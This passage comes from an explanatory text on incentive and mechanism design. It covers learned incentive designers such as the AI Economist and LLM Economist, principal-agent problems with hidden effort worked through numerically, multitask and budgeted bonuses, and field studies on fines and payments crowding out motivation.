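This approach becomes impractical when the list is long. In another test, each of ten players belonged to one of three types, giving 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible combinations. Two of the types learned more slowly when payments were high and so prolonged the payments. The designer instead spent the first 30 steps on payments chosen to reveal the types, which identified them almost perfectly, then steered the players as if its best guess were correct. With random payments, identifying the types as well took more than 300 steps. The designer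 has no such guarantee if its list leaves out the true learning rule.

### Designers that learn by trial and error

These methods come with proofs, while other researchers have trained a program to set the incentives and measured how well it works. In an early example, *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent learns both how to act and how to reward the others.

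In Yang and colleagues' escape room game, one of two agents has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners never solve this, because pulling the lever only lowers an agent's own reward. Adding a "give reward" action helped only in some runs, since a gift changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes and the giver gains nothing in the current one. Yang and colleagues have the giver calculate how its gift will change the recipient's next learning step, and how the recipient's new behaviour will change the giver's own earnings. Their agents came close to the best possible totals, which are 9 with two players and 8 with three, where two have to pull the lever.

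Two of these agents also learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But when one of them faced an ordinary learner, it rewarded that learner for cooperating and defected itself. A player who alone could make binding promises would choose the same arrangement.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a central planner to set income tax rates for simulated agents who gather materials, trade and build houses. The agents learned to maximise their after-tax income minus the burden of work, while the planner learned to maximise social welfare. The researchers compared the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. In a one-step economy where the formula is optimal, the planner found nearly the same rates. The table shows the planner's advantage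 over the formula in the full simulation.

| Measure of social welfare | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the top earner reduced what that agent bought from the others, so their incomes fell too. High earners also learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates, but the planner still did better than the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such rankings depend on the chosen measure of welfare and on the agents having no responses outside the simulation. For example, the simulated agents can't emigrate.

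More recent work has replaced the simulated agents with language models or people. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model with 8 billion parameters acts as the planner, setting tax rates for 100 simulated workers played by the same model with different biographies. Its schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule, compared with 114% for a tuned schedule based on Saez's approach. The abstract says that the planner improves on Saez's solutions, but the tuned schedules did better in both main comparisons. They had an advantage, because the researchers found them by adjusting the planner's own schedule. The planner did worse when workers had too little time to adapt. It reached 62% of the best welfare with tax years of 8 steps, and 90% with 128 steps.

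Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, designed a planner for people who share a resource. In each round, the planner divides the resource among the players, who can keep what they receive or return it with interest. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained the planner on these imitations. According to the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), human groups produced a larger surplus with this planner than when everyone received resources unconditionally or based on past cooperation. The planner was more generous when resources were plentiful and temporarily gave less to players who kept too much. The designer doesn't have to write down people's payoffs, but the approach relies on the imitations responding to new rules as people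 would.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

In all of these cases the designer sees what the agents do. But an employer often sees only the result, which also depends on luck. This is the problem of hidden action, a central case of the principal-agent problem in economics, where the designer is the principal.

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if a worker works hard and 0.4 if not. Hard work costs the worker the equivalent of 10, and the worker could earn nothing elsewhere. If the employer can see effort, it pays 10 for hard work and nothing otherwise. If it can't, it has to pay for success. Let w be the wage after success and 0 the wage after failure. The worker works hard if

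0.8w − 10 ≥ 0.4w,

so w must be at least 25. The employer then pays 0.8 × 25 = 20 on average, twice as much as when effort is visible. The worker keeps the extra 10 as a gain.

The employer has to pay more because it can't charge the worker for failure. If it could, it would pay 15 after success and charge 10 after failure. The gap would still be 25, but the average payment would be 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10.

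| | Wage after success | Wage after failure | Average payment | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effort, hard work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hidden effort, no negative wages | 25 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Hidden effort, charges allowed | 15 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The worker may fail despite working hard, or succeed without doing so, so the designer can't limit its payments or charges to outcomes that never happen, as it can in one-shot games. A worker who dislikes risk would also want extra pay for risking the charge of 10, so charges would no longer bring the cost all the way down to 10.

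In general, if hard work costs c and raises the chance of success from p to q, the average payment without negative wages is

q × c / (q − p).

This costs more when effort has less effect on the result. If the project succeeded 70% of the time without hard work, the wage after success would have to be 100, and the average payment would be 80.

Hidden effort can also make the employer give up on hard work that would be worth doing. If success is worth 40, hard work raises the expected value of the project by 0.4 × 40 = 16 and costs the worker 10. An employer who could see effort would pay for it. An employer who can't would have to pay 20 to gain 16, and so settles for low effort and pays nothing.

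Better monitoring reduces the extra cost. Suppose an inspector catches half of those who don't work hard, regardless of how the project turns out, and never accuses anyone who does. The employer pays only if the project succeeds and the inspector finds nothing wrong. A worker who doesn't work hard is now paid with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, so a wage of about 16.7 is enough. The average payment falls to 13.3, which makes the inspection worth up to 6.7 to the employer. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this framework to systems of several AI agents, and lists better monitoring and feedback based on outcomes as the common remedies for hidden actions.

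### What the designer can't measure

Most jobs involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) showed that paying for the easily measured ones can draw effort away from the rest. In one of its examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

A small example shows how this can make a bonus worse than none. A worker has ten hours, spends x of them on a measured task and the rest on an unmeasured one, and finds an uneven split unpleasant. With a bonus of b per measured hour, the worker maximises

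bx − (x − 5)² / 2,

which gives x = 5 + b for bonuses up to 5. Suppose both tasks are essential, so that the employer's benefit is the product of the hours spent on each. This benefit is

(5 + b)(5 − b) = 25 − b².

With no bonus, the employer gets 25. A bonus of 2 reduces this to 21, and a bonus of 5 to 0, before counting the cost of the bonus.

In this example the bonus can't increase the total hours. If it could, a small bonus might still be worthwhile. Holmström and Milgrom's model allows for this and for workers who dislike risk. They find that a fixed wage can be best when workers will put in some effort without a bonus and the unmeasured task matters enough. An employer can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the others to someone on a fixed wage.

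### A limited budget for bonuses

Even a designer who sees every action may have too small a budget to induce the behaviour they want. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) revisits the policy-teaching problem of getting the best policy within a budget. The budget limits the total bonuses offered, including any the agent doesn't collect.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between several paths, three of which matter here.

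| Path | Agent's reward | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's favourite | 8 | 2 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 |
| Designer's favourite | 6 | 5 |

With a budget of 1, the designer can raise the agent's payoff from the compromise to 8 and gain 3.5 instead of 2, assuming the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. The designer would need a budget of 2 to get its own favourite.

The general problem is NP-hard, but Ben-Porat and colleagues found efficient approximations for two kinds of task. The first is shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way but chance may affect which branch the agent takes. An efficient bonus only compensates the agent for what it gives up, leaving it exactly as well off as with no bonus. The algorithm can therefore calculate the agent's value for each branch in advance, then work backwards from the ends of the tree to decide how to divide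 the budget. With a budget 1% larger, for example, it does at least as well as the best plan within the original budget. The running time grows with the cube of the required precision.

The second kind is a task that has no randomness and lasts a fixed number of steps, H. The algorithm keeps a list of the best available combinations of reward for the agent and reward for the designer. If all rewards are multiples of some small number ε, it finds an optimal plan. Otherwise, its plan may need up to Hε more money and fall up to Hε short of the best result.

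### When a payment changes the motive

So far, every payment has been added to the old payoff without changing it. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) describe a case where this seems to fail. They recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3 at the time, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped it at the start of week 17. The other four centres served as a comparison.

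Late collection increased after the fine began, settled at about twice its earlier level, and stayed high after the fine ended. The comparison centres showed no such rise. The study covered only ten centres in one city, but the increase was large, and a fine that simply added a cost would be expected to reduce late collection.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. One is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. The small fine led them to believe that nothing worse would follow. The other is that the fine changed the social meaning of being late. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, which they felt they should not abuse. Once there was a fine, they treated the extra time as a service they could buy.

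Either explanation fits a simple calculation. Suppose that guilt, or fear of the consequences, deters parents from being late as much as a 25-shekel fine would. If a 10-shekel fine weakens that feeling to the equivalent of 5 shekels, the total deterrent falls from 25 to 15, and more parents come late. A fine of 30 would raise the total to 35 and reduce lateness. When the centre drops the fine, the total falls to 5 unless the old feeling returns. If it doesn't return, lateness should rise further, but the study did not find this.

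The same calculation shows a limit of inferring payoffs from how people respond to payments. A designer who inferred parents' motives from their responses to various fines would estimate a cost of 5. That estimate would be correct while the fine existed, but the designer could not use it to predict what parents would have done if there had never been a fine.

In a second paper from 2000, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini found that the size of a payment matters. They gave 160 students a 50-question test and offered different groups different amounts for each correct answer. They also had pairs of pupils collect donations for charity, and paid some of them a percentage of what they collected, from funds separate from the donations.

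| Payment | Average result |
|---|---|
| Test: nothing | 28 correct answers |
| Test: 0.1 shekels per answer | 23 |
| Test: 1 shekel per answer | 35 |
| Test: 3 shekels per answer | 34 |
| Donations: nothing | 239 shekels collected |
| Donations: 1% | 154 |
| Donations: 10% | 219 |

In both experiments, people did worse with a very small payment than with none. With a larger payment, they did better than with none on the test but not in the collection.

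Later studies suggest that the effect also depends on what people want their behaviour to show about them. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson (2008) asked people in Sweden whether they would take a health examination to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered 50 kronor (about $7), and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. Payment made no significant difference among men. If people agree partly out of generosity, a payment makes their motive less clear, and letting them give the money to charity makes it clear again.

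Other field studies found that payments worked as intended. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) examined thousands of American Red Cross blood drives and found that gifts for donors increased donations, and that more valuable gifts increased them more. However, a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have donated at a nearby drive. *Monetary Incentives Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2021) reported a Swedish trial in which an offer of 200 kronor (about $24) raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points, from a base of about 72%. A follow-up by Schneider and colleagues (2023) looked for unintended harm, such as less willingness to take later doses without payment or a weaker sense of moral duty, and found none.
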